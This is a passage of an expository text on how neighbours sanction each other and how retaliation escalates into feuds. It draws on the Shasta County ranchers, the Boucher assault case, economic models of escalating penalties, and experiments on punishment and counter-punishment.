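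The county attorney first charged Boucher with a misdemeanour, before she knew how badly Paul was hurt. Federal prosecutors then took over the case, and Boucher pleaded guilty to assaulting a member of Congress. The sentencing guidelines recommended 21 to 27 months in prison. The judge gave him 30 days in prison, 100 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine, partly because she saw the attack as "strictly" a dispute between neighbours.

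Prosecutors appealed the sentence, though Paul did not, as Autry (2019) reported in *Court Orders Resentencing for Rene Boucher in Rand Paul Attack*. The appeals court threw the sentence out. It reasoned that few assaults under that guideline have a political motive, so the lack of one did not make this case unusual, and that the lower court had given too little weight to Paul's injuries. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Boucher's appeal in *Boucher v. United States* (2020). That July, in *U.S. v. Boucher* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky refused to dismiss the case, which had returned to it for resentencing.

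A victim who absorbs a loss or telephones the owner can change his mind the next day, but neither neighbour can call off a quarrel once police and prosecutors take it up. Prosecuting Boucher did not separate the two households either. He still lived next door at the first sentencing, and Paul's wife, Kelley, told the court that whenever she walked in her backyard she wondered whether he was watching from his windows.

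## Why the first sanction is small, and whether graduated sanctions work better

People in Shasta County thought a neighbour should telephone before shooting a stray animal, and American legislators have written a similar preference into statutes. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, cites federal laws that double the penalty for repeat water pollution offences, triple it for repeat offences involving hazardous substances, and allow up to ten times the base penalty for repeat breaches of workplace safety rules. Economists have found it surprisingly hard to show that escalating penalties are a good deterrent, though most people see them as common sense.

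### A penalty that ignores the record

In the standard economic model, a good penalty makes an offender bear the harm he does to others, adjusted for the chance that nobody catches him. If an offence does harm *h* and the chance of detection is *p*, the penalty *s* should be

s = h / p

If an offence does $100 of harm and is detected one time in ten, the penalty should be $1,000, so that the offender expects to lose $100 per offence. He will then offend only if the offence is worth more than $100 to him. The penalty does not depend on his past offences. A steer eats as much grass on its tenth visit as on its first, so an owner who pays for the grass every time is like a regular customer. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, also compares repeat crimes to repeat purchases.

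Neighbours don't think of crossings as purchases, and they want people to stop crossing. But even an aim of preventing every crossing doesn't explain why the first sanction is small. A victim could from the start threaten a sanction heavy enough to stop anyone who can be deterred. Anyone who crossed anyway could not be deterred, so punishing him more harshly the next time would achieve nothing.

Dana thinks the record does matter, but that for some offences it should make the penalty lighter, because the authorities find it easier to catch people they have caught before. The police have a known burglar's fingerprints, and an environmental inspector with time for only a few audits will visit firms that have already broken the rules. If breaking a pollution standard does $200 of harm, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent for a firm with a clean record and 30 per cent for one with a previous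 offence, the formula gives a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and about $667 for the second. Similarly, once a landowner has traced a stray to a neighbouring ranch, he knows the brand and will keep an eye on that stretch of fence.

Dana adds a psychological reason for lighter repeat penalties. People tend to overestimate their chances of getting away with an offence until they are caught, and the experience then stays vivid for a while. He says his argument is strongest for regulatory offences, which inspectors have to look for, and weakest for crimes such as assault and murder. He also admits that researchers can hardly measure how the chance of detection changes with an offender's record, because offenders don't report their undetected offences.

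### Reasons to start low

Miceli reviews several decades of attempts to justify penalties that rise with an offender's record. In models close to the standard one, the best penalty usually stays flat or falls as the record grows. Economists have had to add other factors to make it rise, and the ones that matter most for neighbours are mistakes, hidden differences between offenders, learning, and the value of a clean record.

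The economist George Stigler suggested in 1970 that a first offence may be an accident. Someone with several offences has probably committed at least some of them deliberately, and threats can influence only deliberate offences. This fits stray cattle well, since most get through old fences without anyone intending it.

A small first penalty also deters more than its size suggests if accidents are likely. Suppose a first crossing costs an owner $10 in trouble and apologies, and a second within the year costs him $200. He is considering letting his cattle in on purpose, but knows there is a 30 per cent chance that some will get out by accident later in the year. If he has already let them in once, that accident will cost him $200 instead of $10. The expected cost of the deliberate crossing is therefore $67, which is $10 now plus 30 per cent of the extra $190.

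Offenders also differ in how much they gain, and a victim can't see this in advance. If a man lets his cattle in even though he expects to lose $50 for it, the grass must be worth more than $50 to him, so a low first penalty separates offenders who gain little from those who gain more. Miceli builds his own model on this idea. Some of his offenders would stop if the penalty were large enough, others would not stop for any penalty, and penalties cost money to impose. He concludes that a light first penalty is cheaper when enough offenders can't be deterred, because a heavy one would mostly fall on them.

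Saving money on punishment is not enough to justify a light first step, which must also change what some people do afterwards. Suppose everyone has two chances to offend, each offence does $100 of harm, and each dollar of penalty costs the enforcer a dollar to impose. Half the people would stop if they faced a $150 penalty, and the other half would never stop. If the enforcer imposes that penalty from the start, half the people offend twice at a cost of $250 each time, which averages $250 per person. If he penalises only the second offence, everyone offends once and half offend again, so the average is $100 plus half of $250, or $225. If he never penalises anyone, the average is only $200, but Miceli excludes that option because it deters nobody. The result doesn't depend on these numbers. In his model, the cost of the rising schedule is always exactly halfway between the cost of never punishing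 and the cost of punishing hard from the start, so it can't be the cheapest of the three.

A small first sanction can work by teaching people the rule. Miceli (2023), in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*, develops Dana's suggestion that some people break a law only because they don't know about it, and stop once they find out, however small the penalty. Others know the law and calculate whether breaking it is worthwhile. The enforcer can't tell the two groups apart, so he has to treat everyone's first offence the same way.

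In terms of neighbours, suppose that a crossing does $100 of harm, that a calculating owner saves $50 by allowing it, and that every $1 the victim takes from an owner costs the victim $2 in trouble, risk and ill feeling. If the victim takes $50 from the first crossing on, calculating owners keep their cattle at home. But each owner who didn't know better lets cattle cross once, which does $100 of harm and costs the victim another $100 to punish. If the victim only gives notice the first time, every owner allows one crossing and then stops, because calculating owners would lose $50 for a second. Punishing the first crossing therefore costs $200 for each unknowing owner and nothing for the rest, while giving notice costs $100 for every owner. Notice is cheaper if more than half of the owners who might allow a crossing don't know better. Miceli finds that the threshold is the same when the enforcer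 catches only some offences.

Nearly everyone in Shasta County knew the norm that owners are responsible for their animals, but an owner often didn't know that his cattle were out. A telephone call cures either kind of ignorance. The weakness of the scheme is that an owner gets one crossing without penalty from each neighbour, so an owner with ten neighbours could get ten unless the neighbours tell each other.

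Repeat offenders also have less reputation left to lose. Dana points out that a first conviction for securities fraud damages a person's reputation far more than a fourth. As the social penalty shrinks, the legal one has to grow to keep the total the same. Suppose a loss of $100 would make an owner mend his fence. If the first bad story about him costs him $80 in goodwill, the victim needs to add only $20. Once the neighbours' opinion of him can fall no further, the victim has to impose nearly the whole $100 himself. This would explain why victims turned to damage after gossip had stopped working. It also implies that a man like Frank Ellis, who had little reputation to lose, needed a heavy sanction from the start.

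A record of past offences changes all three quantities in the condition *p* × *S* > *g*. It raises *p*, because the neighbour is now watching, and this favours a lighter sanction. It also removes the part of *S* that came from losing a good name and suggests that *g* is larger than the victim had supposed, and both of these favour a heavier one. Which effect is largest will vary from offence to offence. After long study of this literature, Miceli came to believe in 2012 that purely economic models miss an important reason for escalating penalties, which is that they just "feel right".

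### What a second crossing tells the victim

The feeling may rest on a sound inference about people. Suppose 10 per cent of neighbours are careless, and their cattle stray in 40 per cent of months, while a careful neighbour's stray in 5 per cent. A landowner finds a stray and wonders which sort of neighbour he has.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 neighbours are careless, and that the cattle of 40 of them stray in a given month. The other 900 are careful, and the cattle of 45 of them stray. Of the 85 neighbours whose cattle stray that month, 40, or 47 per cent, are careless. A landowner who assumed that a single crossing was an accident would therefore still be slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

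A second stray the next month makes it much more likely that the owner is careless. Of the 40 careless owners, 16 (40 per cent) have a second stray, compared with about 2.25 of the 45 careful ones (5 per cent). The chance that an owner with strays in two successive months is careless is therefore 16 out of 18.25, or 88 per cent.

| What the landowner has seen | Chance that the neighbour is careless |
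|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One crossing | 47% |
| One crossing, then a quiet month | 36% |
| One crossing, then five quiet months | 8% |
| Crossings in two successive months | 88% |
| Crossings in three successive months | 98% |

Whether a landowner should respond harshly depends on what a mistake would cost him. Suppose a heavy sanction saves him $200 in later damage if his neighbour is careless, but costs him $300 in lost help and a needless quarrel if the neighbour is careful. The sanction is worth using only if the chance that the neighbour is careless is above 60 per cent, which is $300 divided by the $500 total. He would lose about $65 on average by using it after one crossing, and gain about $138 by using it after two. A telephone call costs him almost nothing either way, so he calls after the first crossing and keeps the heavy sanction for the second.

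The call also makes a second crossing more informative. The calculation treats the two crossings as independent, but cattle that have found a hole in a fence will go through it again whether their owner is careful or not. If nobody has told the owner, the second crossing shows only that the hole is still there, and the chance that he is careless stays near 47 per cent. A careful owner who has been told will mend the fence, so a second crossing after the call is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

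By the same reasoning, a victim should not always start low. If half the neighbours were careless, instead of a tenth, a single crossing would put the chance that this neighbour is careless at 89 per cent, and the victim could skip the call. Waiting also makes no sense when one more crossing could be a disaster, as with a dog that has already bitten a child. The rates in the example are invented, and a real landowner has only a rough idea of how often a careful neighbour's cattle get out. If he is already angry, he is likely to guess too low.

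### The trouble with never forgiving

Game theorists have studied the grim trigger, a much harsher rule than any in Shasta County. Each side cooperates until the other first fails to cooperate, and then never cooperates again. The threat is attractive because no loss is larger than losing all future dealings. If nobody ever makes a mistake, it also does no harm, because nobody has to carry it out.

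When neighbours make mistakes, somebody does have to carry out the threat, usually soon. A careful neighbour whose cattle stray in 5 per cent of months has a 54 per cent chance of getting through a year without a crossing and a less than 5 per cent chance of getting through five years. If two careful ranchers live side by side and each applies the rule to the other, their cooperation lasts about ten months on average. They then lose each other's help with fences and fires for good.

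The chance of punishing a careful neighbour falls steeply if the victim waits for crossings in successive months before punishing. The next table shows the average time each kind of neighbour would take to trigger a harsh response.

| Harsh response after | Careful neighbour | Careless neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 20 months | 2.5 months |
| Crossings in two successive months | 35 years | 9 months |
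| Crossings in three successive months | about 700 years | 2 years |

A victim who waits for a second crossing puts up with a careless neighbour for about six months longer, but he can expect to live beside a careful one for decades without a needless break. Waiting for a third gains him almost nothing with careful neighbours and means another fifteen months with careless ones. The figures again assume that crossings are independent, so the real gap between careful and careless owners will be smaller. They also leave out the victim's own errors, such as misreading a brand and blaming the wrong ranch. These errors make a permanent punishment even more dangerous, so a rule that forgives an occasional lapse is safer.

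Regulators have to make the same judgement about firms. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe an enforcement pyramid. An inspector starts with advice and persuasion, and if the firm doesn't respond, he moves up to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of its licence. When the firm starts to comply, he moves back down. They argue that persuasion works better when the firm can see where a refusal would lead. Dana quotes an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency who described much the same practice to the Senate in 1997, starting with an order or a small fine and going to court if that failed. Unlike a rancher, a regulator has files, staff and legal powers for every level. Official sanctions were rarely used in Shasta, where the animal control office impounded one stray in three years.

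### Models of graduated and strict punishment

Researchers who model punishment use "graduated" in several senses. A sanction may grow with the offender's record, as in this account, or it may grow with the size of the offence or the number of offenders. Results for one kind may not hold for another.

Fines that grow with a person's offence may give the whole group its highest total payoff, according to the summary of Iwasa and Lee (2013) in Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*. Iwasa and Lee's title, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, adds the condition that people differ. For example, suppose one rancher has flat land with good fences and another has steep forest, where he can't keep every animal in. A large fixed fine for any straying would keep the first rancher's cattle at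 home. The second would pay it every year whatever he did, so he would have no reason to let two animals stray rather than twenty. If the fine rose with the number of strays, he would have a reason to keep that number low. The model leaves out the cost of punishing and any change in people's strategies over time.

Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, included both of these in a simulation of 2,500 individuals. They played in groups of four, and each contributed between 0 and 1 to a common fund. Every player then punished others whose contribution fell below his own threshold. Strict punishment did the same damage to everyone below the threshold. Under graduated punishment, the damage grew smoothly as the contribution fell. Punishing someone lowered the punisher's own score, and in the main simulations it lowered the target's score by ten times as much. Players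 with low scores were more likely to die and be replaced by the offspring of others, so successful habits spread. The researchers ran the simulation for a million generations and averaged the results of 50 runs.

Without punishment there was almost no cooperation. Strict punishment produced more cooperation when players always dealt with the same nearest neighbours, and graduated punishment produced more when they met random partners. Among fixed neighbours, a player who raised his threshold soon got higher contributions from the people around him. Among random partners, a strict punisher took the full loss from punishing people he would probably never meet again, and graduated punishment reduced that loss.

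Shimao and Nakamaru suggest that strict punishment would therefore evolve in small, settled societies and graduated punishment in more fluid ones. Their model doesn't quite apply to the ranchers of Shasta County, who were settled but began with a telephone call. Its players never make mistakes, so a low contribution always reflects a selfish disposition, whereas the main reason for treating a first stray gently is that it may be an accident. Its punishers can also gain because the people they hurt are more likely to die and leave room for others, which has no clear parallel on a ranch. The finding that fixed neighbours adjust to each other's standards does carry over. A settled group may well do better with strict punishment where accidents are rare and everyone knows the rules.

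Couto and colleagues modelled a graduated sanction that grows with the number of offenders. Groups of four, drawn from a population of 100, needed at least three members to contribute a tenth of their money. If fewer did, everyone in the group risked losing what they had left, as countries might if they fail to limit climate change. Some contributors also paid a tax to fund an institution that fined those who hadn't contributed. Under the strict policy, the fine and the tax were fixed. Under the graduated policy, both rose with the number of offenders, and their averages over all possible numbers of offenders equalled the fixed amounts.

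When the risk of loss was low, groups with graduated fines and taxes succeeded more than three times as often as groups with fixed ones. Graduated fines with a fixed tax led more people to contribute but hardly more to pay for the institution, since the tax was due even when there was nobody to fine. Enforcement improved when the tax fell as offences became rarer. Ordinary self-help also costs less when offences are rare. A rancher whose neighbours keep their cattle in spends nothing on enforcement that year, whereas a county still has to pay its animal control officer.

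| Model | What the sanction grows with | Cost to those who punish | Where graduated sanctions did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwasa and Lee | Size of a person's offence | None | Where people differ from each other |
| Shimao and Nakamaru | Size of a person's shortfall | A payment for each act of punishment | Among random partners, but not among fixed neighbours |
| Couto and colleagues | Number of offenders in the group | A tax, fixed or rising with offences | Mostly where the risk of collective loss was low |

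None of the three examines a penalty that increases with a person's record of offences. Shimao and Nakamaru list severe punishment of repeat offenders as future work.

### Evidence from commons and laboratories

The field evidence for graduated sanctions comes mainly from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). Ostrom compared communities that had long managed a shared resource, such as a pasture, a forest or an irrigation system, with some fragile and failed arrangements. She found that in the long-lasting communities, other users of the resource, or officials answerable to them, usually penalised rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence, and she made this one of her design principles.

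Cases like these show that a community with light first penalties can last for generations, but they can't show that the penalties are why it lasted. The same communities also had clear boundaries, rules fitted to local conditions and users who kept watch on each other. The influence may also run the other way, since a community with few serious offenders can be gentle with the occasional one.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed later studies of the design principles in 2010 and judged the principles well supported overall. As Shimao and Nakamaru report it, the review describes sanctions that rise with either the severity or the repetition of offences, which are two different things. By that description, a community that fined a man more for cutting ten trees than for cutting one would have graduated sanctions even if it ignored his record. Most of the studies reviewed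 were also case studies in which several principles appeared together, so it is hard to credit any one principle with the result.

Historical evidence is less favourable to graduated sanctions. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) examined several centuries of rules from European commons. Commoners did not always prefer sanctions as a way to deal with people who took more than their share. Those who could govern their own resources used fewer sanctions, mainly to protect the resources most at risk. Graduated sanctions seemed less important than Ostrom had suggested, and communities kept them mainly for immediate threats to the commons.

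These sources have the advantage of following the same institutions over time, but they record formal penalties better than the responses that came before them. A villager who grazed one cow too many may have had a quiet word from a neighbour and cold looks in church long before anyone wrote down a fine, and the rule book would list only the fine. The finding therefore counts against the importance of graduated *fines*, but it is much weaker evidence about graduated sanctions that begin with talk.

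The most direct test is a laboratory experiment reported in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024). Participants drew on a shared resource and could punish each other for taking too much. The sanctions were either strict or grew with the offender's record. The researchers imposed one of these systems on some groups and let others choose.

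In a single laboratory experiment, graduated sanctions did better than strict ones in the long term, but the evidence that sanctions work better when the group has chosen them was only partial. The early lenient steps may have given people time to correct themselves, or kept punished players from turning against the group. Strict sanctions may also have wasted more money on punishing people who had already stopped breaking the rules. The result doesn't show which explanation is right. "Long term" here means the later rounds of a game, and the participants had no real boundaries to maintain or neighbours to deal with afterwards. Until others repeat the experiment, it can support only a moderate preference for graduated sanctions.

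Researchers have more thoroughly tested the basic claim that groups do better when they can sanction at all. In a 2006 experiment with 84 participants, groups whose members could reward cooperators and punish those who held back grew larger and earned more than groups without these powers. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* reports a repeat of the experiment in seven laboratories. Five met every criterion the researchers had set in advance, and the other two found weaker effects in the same direction. Because members could both reward and punish, these results don't isolate the effect of punishment, and they don't compare mild first penalties with harsh ones.

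Most of the sanctions in this evidence came from a group or an institution. The irrigators in Ostrom's cases enforced a rule they shared, often through a guard or an elected official, and the historical commoners had written regulations. Group enforcement makes it much easier to graduate sanctions. A village that records its fines knows whether a man is on his second offence or his fifth, and he can't easily claim that the penalty is a personal grudge. An injured rancher has only his mental account with the owner, who may remember it differently. The rancher is also both victim and judge. The evidence that graduated sanctions help is therefore mostly about shared enforcement, and it applies best to neighbours when others in the district know what happened and agree on what stage the quarrel has reached.

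### How the steps compare

Some steps of the Shasta ladder mainly change the chance of a sanction, while others mainly change its severity. There is more evidence of deterrence for some steps than for others.

| Step | Effect on the chance of a sanction (*p*) | Effect on its severity (*S*) | Evidence that it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the owner | Raises it, because he learns that someone has noticed and knows his brand | Adds almost nothing | Talk raised harvests in a shared-resource experiment, mostly through agreements made beforehand |
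| Gossip | Raises it, because more people are watching | Adds lost favours, if he needs any | Good in group games, especially with exclusion; mostly single stories among neighbours |
| Damage to animals | Adds little, unless the victim has given a warning | Adds a great deal | Ranchers admitted they were afraid of it; fines worked well in some games and poorly in others |
| Complaint to officials | Adds little where officials seldom act | Could be large, if they close the range | One clear case, in which Ellis fenced a road |
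| Lawsuit | Adds little, because almost nobody sues | Small if an insurer pays | None from Shasta County |

The table suggests a reason for the order that doesn't depend on fairness or on guessing the owner's character. The mild steps easily raise *p*, the owner's estimate of the chance of losing his animal, and a severe threat has little effect while *p* is low. An owner who saves $30 by leaving a $375 yearling on his neighbour's pasture will fetch it only if he puts that chance above 8 per cent. A telephone call showing him that his neighbour is watching the fence and knows the brand may be enough to raise his estimate past that point, so the neighbour doesn't have to shoot the animal.

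## How retaliation turns into a feud

If the neighbour does shoot the yearling, its owner may accept that he deserved it and mend his fence. Or he may decide that killing the animal was far too harsh a punishment for a night's grazing, and cut the neighbour's fence in return. This is *counter-punishment*, which means punishing someone for having punished you. The neighbour thinks the shooting settled the matter, so he sees the cut fence as a new wrong and now has a reason to retaliate that is unrelated to the grazing.

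A feud has begun once both neighbours treat the latest injury as reason enough to retaliate. It can then continue even if they forget what started it. According to the Max Planck Society's *An eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth*, people caught up in blood feuds often no longer remember the original quarrel.

### Why people answer a sanction

The quarrel between Doug Heinz and Frank Ellis shows why a person may not accept that a sanction settles the matter. Heinz wanted payment for feeding the cattle he had seized, while Ellis wanted payment for the weight they had lost. People who impose a sanction seldom see all the damage it does. For example, a man who drives a neighbour's six cows up the valley knows that he spent a morning on it, but not that their owner missed a sale while looking for them.

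The two men also disagreed about the norm. Ellis believed, wrongly, that he could drive cattle across any unfenced land in open range. Even a small penalty looks like an attack to someone who believes he owes nothing.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Ellis sued Heinz for shooting two cows, and Heinz denied shooting them. If Heinz was telling the truth, he faced a penalty for something he hadn't done and couldn't avoid the next one by behaving better.

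People may also be wrong about why someone is punishing them. *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Munoz and Nikiforakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which the punisher was sometimes the victim of a selfish act and sometimes an unaffected third party. Punishment by the victim was 66.3 per cent more likely to trigger counter-punishment, and victims who punished lost 64.6 per cent more to it than third parties did. Survey respondents who judged identical punishments thought the victim much more likely than the third party to have an ulterior motive. This is a problem for self-help between neighbours, because the punisher is nearly always the victim.

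Finally, a man may accept that he was in the wrong and still hit back because other people are watching. Ellis called Heinz "boy", an insult that is hard to ignore in front of the neighbours. Fouka and Schläpfer, in *Culture Clash*, distinguish two kinds of reputation. One depends on whether a person has cooperated in the past, and the other, which they call a "culture of honor", depends on whether he has punished those who wronged him. Either kind can keep people cooperating within a group. But where people judge a man by whether he has punished those who wronged him, ignoring an insult may harm him more than answering it.

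These causes call for different remedies. A mediator can show someone that he has misread a brand much more easily than he can restore a man's standing in the district.

### When replies grow and when they fade

A simple model shows when a quarrel grows. Suppose that each side feels a harm as *m* times what the other meant, and returns a share *r* of what it feels. Each reply is then *r* × *m* times the last one. If the original harm is *h*, the harm done by the *n*th reply is

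h × (r × m)ⁿ

If *m* is 1.4, each side feels a harm as 40 per cent worse than the other intended. The table shows what happens after $30 of damage when both sides return all the harm they feel (*r* = 1) and when they return only 60 per cent of it (*r* = 0.6).

| Reply | Harm if *r* = 1 | Harm if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original damage | $30 | $30 |
| First | $42 | $25 |
| Second | $59 | $21 |
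| Third | $82 | $18 |
| Fourth | $115 | $15 |
| Fifth | $161 | $13 |
| Sixth | $226 | $11 |

When both sides repay in full, the harm after six replies is 7.5 times the original, although neither ever meant to do more than get even. When both hold back, it falls to about a third. Replies fade if

r × m < 1

With *m* at 1.4, this means returning less than about 71 cents for every dollar of harm felt.

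A fading quarrel can still do a lot of harm. If *r* × *m* is 0.84, as in the last column, the total harm, including the original damage, is $30 ÷ (1 − 0.84), or about $188. A shared norm would reduce this total by shrinking the first reply. An owner who feels the penalty as a $42 loss has only $12 to complain about if he accepts that he deserved to lose $30, but the full $42 if he thinks he deserved nothing.

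A quarrel dies out if the harm shrinks over each full exchange, so one patient neighbour can stop a quarrel with a hot-headed one. If both feel 1.4 times the harm done to them and the hot-headed one returns all that he feels, the patient one has to return less than about 51 per cent of what he feels, which takes a lot of restraint when he believes he is the victim.

Concern for standing changes the result more seriously. Suppose each man adds $10 to his reply to show that he isn't afraid. Even with *r* × *m* at 0.84, the harm now rises from $30 towards $62.50 a reply and stays there, because at that level the $10 replaces the 16 per cent that restraint takes off. The condition for replies to fade therefore depends on people answering only the harm and being able to choose any amount. A rancher who feels $42 worse off, and can reply only by shooting a $375 yearling, makes the quarrel about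 nine times larger in one step.

Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, measured this kind of growth in six pairs of people who took turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor first pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. That person then pressed on the other's finger for three seconds, and they alternated for eight turns. The experimenters told each participant to match the force he had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told. The force grew in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent a turn. At that rate, it would grow about thirteenfold over eight turns.

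In the model, the instructions set *r* at 1, and *m* came out at 1.38. A second experiment with twelve people suggested why. They pressed too hard when they used a finger to match a force they had felt, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. The researchers concluded that people feel a force they produce themselves about half as strongly as the same force from outside, because they partly cancel out sensations they can predict from their own movements.

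The experiment shows that two people who are both trying to be fair can escalate without anger or dishonesty. Its value of *m* can't be used for cattle or fences, because a man who shoots a steer doesn't press on anybody. He acts through a tool, as the people with joysticks did, and they judged force fairly well. Neighbours probably do misjudge the harm they cause, but mainly because they don't see it.

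### Tit-for-tat after one mistake

Retaliation can also continue indefinitely without escalating. Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of reciprocity in game theory, is to cooperate at first and then do whatever the other side did last time. Two people who follow it cooperate indefinitely if neither makes a mistake.

Suppose Jones and Smith help each other with fences every season. Helping costs $20 and is worth $100 to the person helped. In the second season, Jones mixes up the dates and doesn't come.

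| Season | Jones | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps | Helps |
| 2 | Fails to come, by mistake | Helps |
| 3 | Helps, because Smith helped | Refuses, because Jones didn't come |
| 4 | Refuses, because Smith refused | Helps, because Jones helped |
| 5 | Helps, because Smith helped | Refuses, because Jones refused |

From then on, they take turns refusing. Each gains $100 in one season and loses $20 in the next, an average of $40 a season, down from $80. Each refusal exactly matches the last, so *r* × *m* is 1, and the quarrel neither grows nor fades. Each man is following a rule that most people would call fair.

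Only another mistake can get them out of this pattern. If the man whose turn it is to refuse helps by accident, they go back to helping each other. If the man whose turn it is to help forgets, both keep refusing. When each kind of mistake is equally likely, they spend half their time in the long run taking turns to refuse, a quarter helping each other and a quarter refusing each other. The average is still $40 a season. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise it, because the men then stay stuck for longer as well as cooperating for longer.

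Real neighbours can explain their mistakes, which the rule does not account for. Jones can telephone Smith to say that he got the dates wrong, and Smith then has to decide whether to believe him.

### Letting players punish back

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, fines greatly raised contributions to a common project, but players never learned who had fined them. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis gave players that information and let them fine their punishers in return. He reports in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008) that cooperative players became less willing to punish selfish ones. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no fines.

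*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, describes an experiment with students in London. They played much the same game as Fehr and Gächter's, but anyone who was fined then learned who had fined them and could fine only that person in return.

When group members changed every period, contributions rose from 3.97 to 6.80 tokens in one session and from 3.24 to 5.83 in another, but fell from 3.55 to 2.47 in a third. The paper reports an average gain of 5 per cent, but its session figures work out to about 40 per cent, or 1.4 tokens, so one of its numbers must be wrong. Even the larger gain is much smaller than the 3.5 tokens that fines added in a comparison session where nobody could retaliate. Contributions also declined over the ten periods, as they usually do without punishment.

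Players imposed 136 fines and retaliated against only about a quarter of them. Just over half of these replies used as many points as the original fine, 13 per cent used more, and roughly a third used fewer. Most replies were therefore consistent with *r* × *m* at or below 1. Players could not respond to retaliation.

The threat was enough to discourage punishment. At these low contributions a player earned around 22 tokens, and a one-point reply took away a tenth of that. A one in four chance of such a reply therefore raised the expected cost of a point from one token to about 1.55, not counting any unpleasantness.

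### Five rounds of fines

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated the effect of revenge from other ways people respond when they can see each other's fines. For instance, a player may punish the others for failing to fine a selfish member. The researchers call this sanction enforcement and expected it to raise contributions.

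The 120 French undergraduates each played one of five versions of the game, with six groups of four per version. Each group stayed together for 20 periods. The computer reshuffled the players' labels after each period, so nobody could knowingly retaliate against a particular player for something done in an earlier period.

| Version | Rounds of fines per period | What players learned about the first round of fines | Average contribution (out of 20) |
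|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | Not who had fined them | 15.49 |
| No revenge | 2 | Who had fined other people, but not who had fined them | 16.17 |
| Revenge only | 2 | Who had fined them, and nothing else | 7.21 |
| Full information | 2 | Everything | 10.59 |
| Six stages | 5 | Everything, after every round | 9.93 |

Contributions in the revenge-only version were less than half those in the baseline. Sanction enforcement affected contributions in the expected direction, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. When players could both take revenge and enforce sanctions, revenge had the larger effect.

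In the revenge-only version, players who received fines in the second round handed out fewer in the next period. Retaliating therefore protected a selfish player from some later fines. In the no-revenge version, players couldn't know who had fined them, but they still tried to get even. They apparently guessed that it was whoever had fined other people most, and fined that person. Some of these guesses were presumably wrong, so players punished people who hadn't fined them, much as a rancher might shoot the nearest neighbour's steer without knowing who shot his.

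The six-stage version cost players the most. If nobody had contributed or fined anyone, each player would have earned 20 tokens. Average earnings stayed below that throughout and were negative in the first few periods. At the average contribution of 9.93, players would have earned about 26 tokens each without fines. They received 4.11 punishment points a period, enough to take 41 per cent of what they had earned from the project. They punished more in the fifth and last round than in the three before it, and the researchers suspect that some were saving their fines until nobody could retaliate.

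In one exchange, during the third period, player A contributed 12 tokens and player D contributed nothing, which left A with 20.8 tokens and D with 32.8 before any fines. A fined D five points. D replied with one, A with three, D with two and A with two more. The ten points D received wiped out his earnings, and the three A received took 30 per cent of his. Both also had to pay for the points they had used. Counting only these fines, A finished the period about half a token in debt and D three tokens in debt.

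No reply in that exchange was heavier than A's first fine. People can ruin each other with moderate replies if neither stops, although in the model the danger is that replies grow heavier.

### Longer games

Players who can see a feud coming often avoid starting it. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011), players could keep punishing each other, so the number of rounds of fines depended on them. They recognised the danger and punished in ways that prevented feuds. When a feud could continue into later periods, they punished much less, and cooperation and earnings fell progressively below those of groups in which nobody could retaliate against a fine.

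That game lasted ten periods, which might have been too short for the gains from fines to cover their cost. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a similar game that ran for 30 periods with 120 students in Melbourne, with ten groups in each of three versions. In the version with open fines, players kept the same identifying number throughout, so they could wait until a later period to take revenge. A new round of fines followed as long as somebody had used fines in the last one and others could still respond.

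| | No fines | One round of anonymous fines | Open fines, with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all periods (out of 20) | 5.17 | 13.54 | 12.63 |
| Average earnings, periods 16 to 30 (tokens) | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

Anonymous fines clearly raised earnings in the second half. Open fines kept contributions almost as high, but earnings exceeded those without fines by so little that the difference could be chance. The researchers attribute this to feuds between some players, which kept spending on punishment from declining. With only ten groups in each version, the gap between open and anonymous fines could also be chance, so the result is better evidence that open fines failed to raise earnings than that they did worse than anonymous ones.

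The experiments gave different results on whether cooperation survives when people can retaliate against a fine. It collapsed in the 2008 study but held up in this one. One possible reason is that each token spent on a fine took three tokens from the target here but only two in the 2008 study's ten-period game, and people are more likely to keep contributing when fines are heavier. The results on earnings are much more consistent. When people can retaliate, it is hard for a group to end up richer than it would have been without fines.

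### Conflicting norms and fines on cooperators

In the games so far, everyone has gained equally from the common project, so equal contributions are the obvious standard. Suppose that two members of a group get 0.5 tokens for each token in the project and the other two get 0.3. If everybody contributes 20, the first two earn 40 tokens each from the project and the others earn 24. One of the others may reasonably think that people who gain more should put in more. If the first two contribute 20 each, the others would have to contribute about 8.6 each for everyone to end up with the same earnings. A high earner who believes in equal contributions will see that as selfish and impose a fine, which the person fined will also see as selfish.

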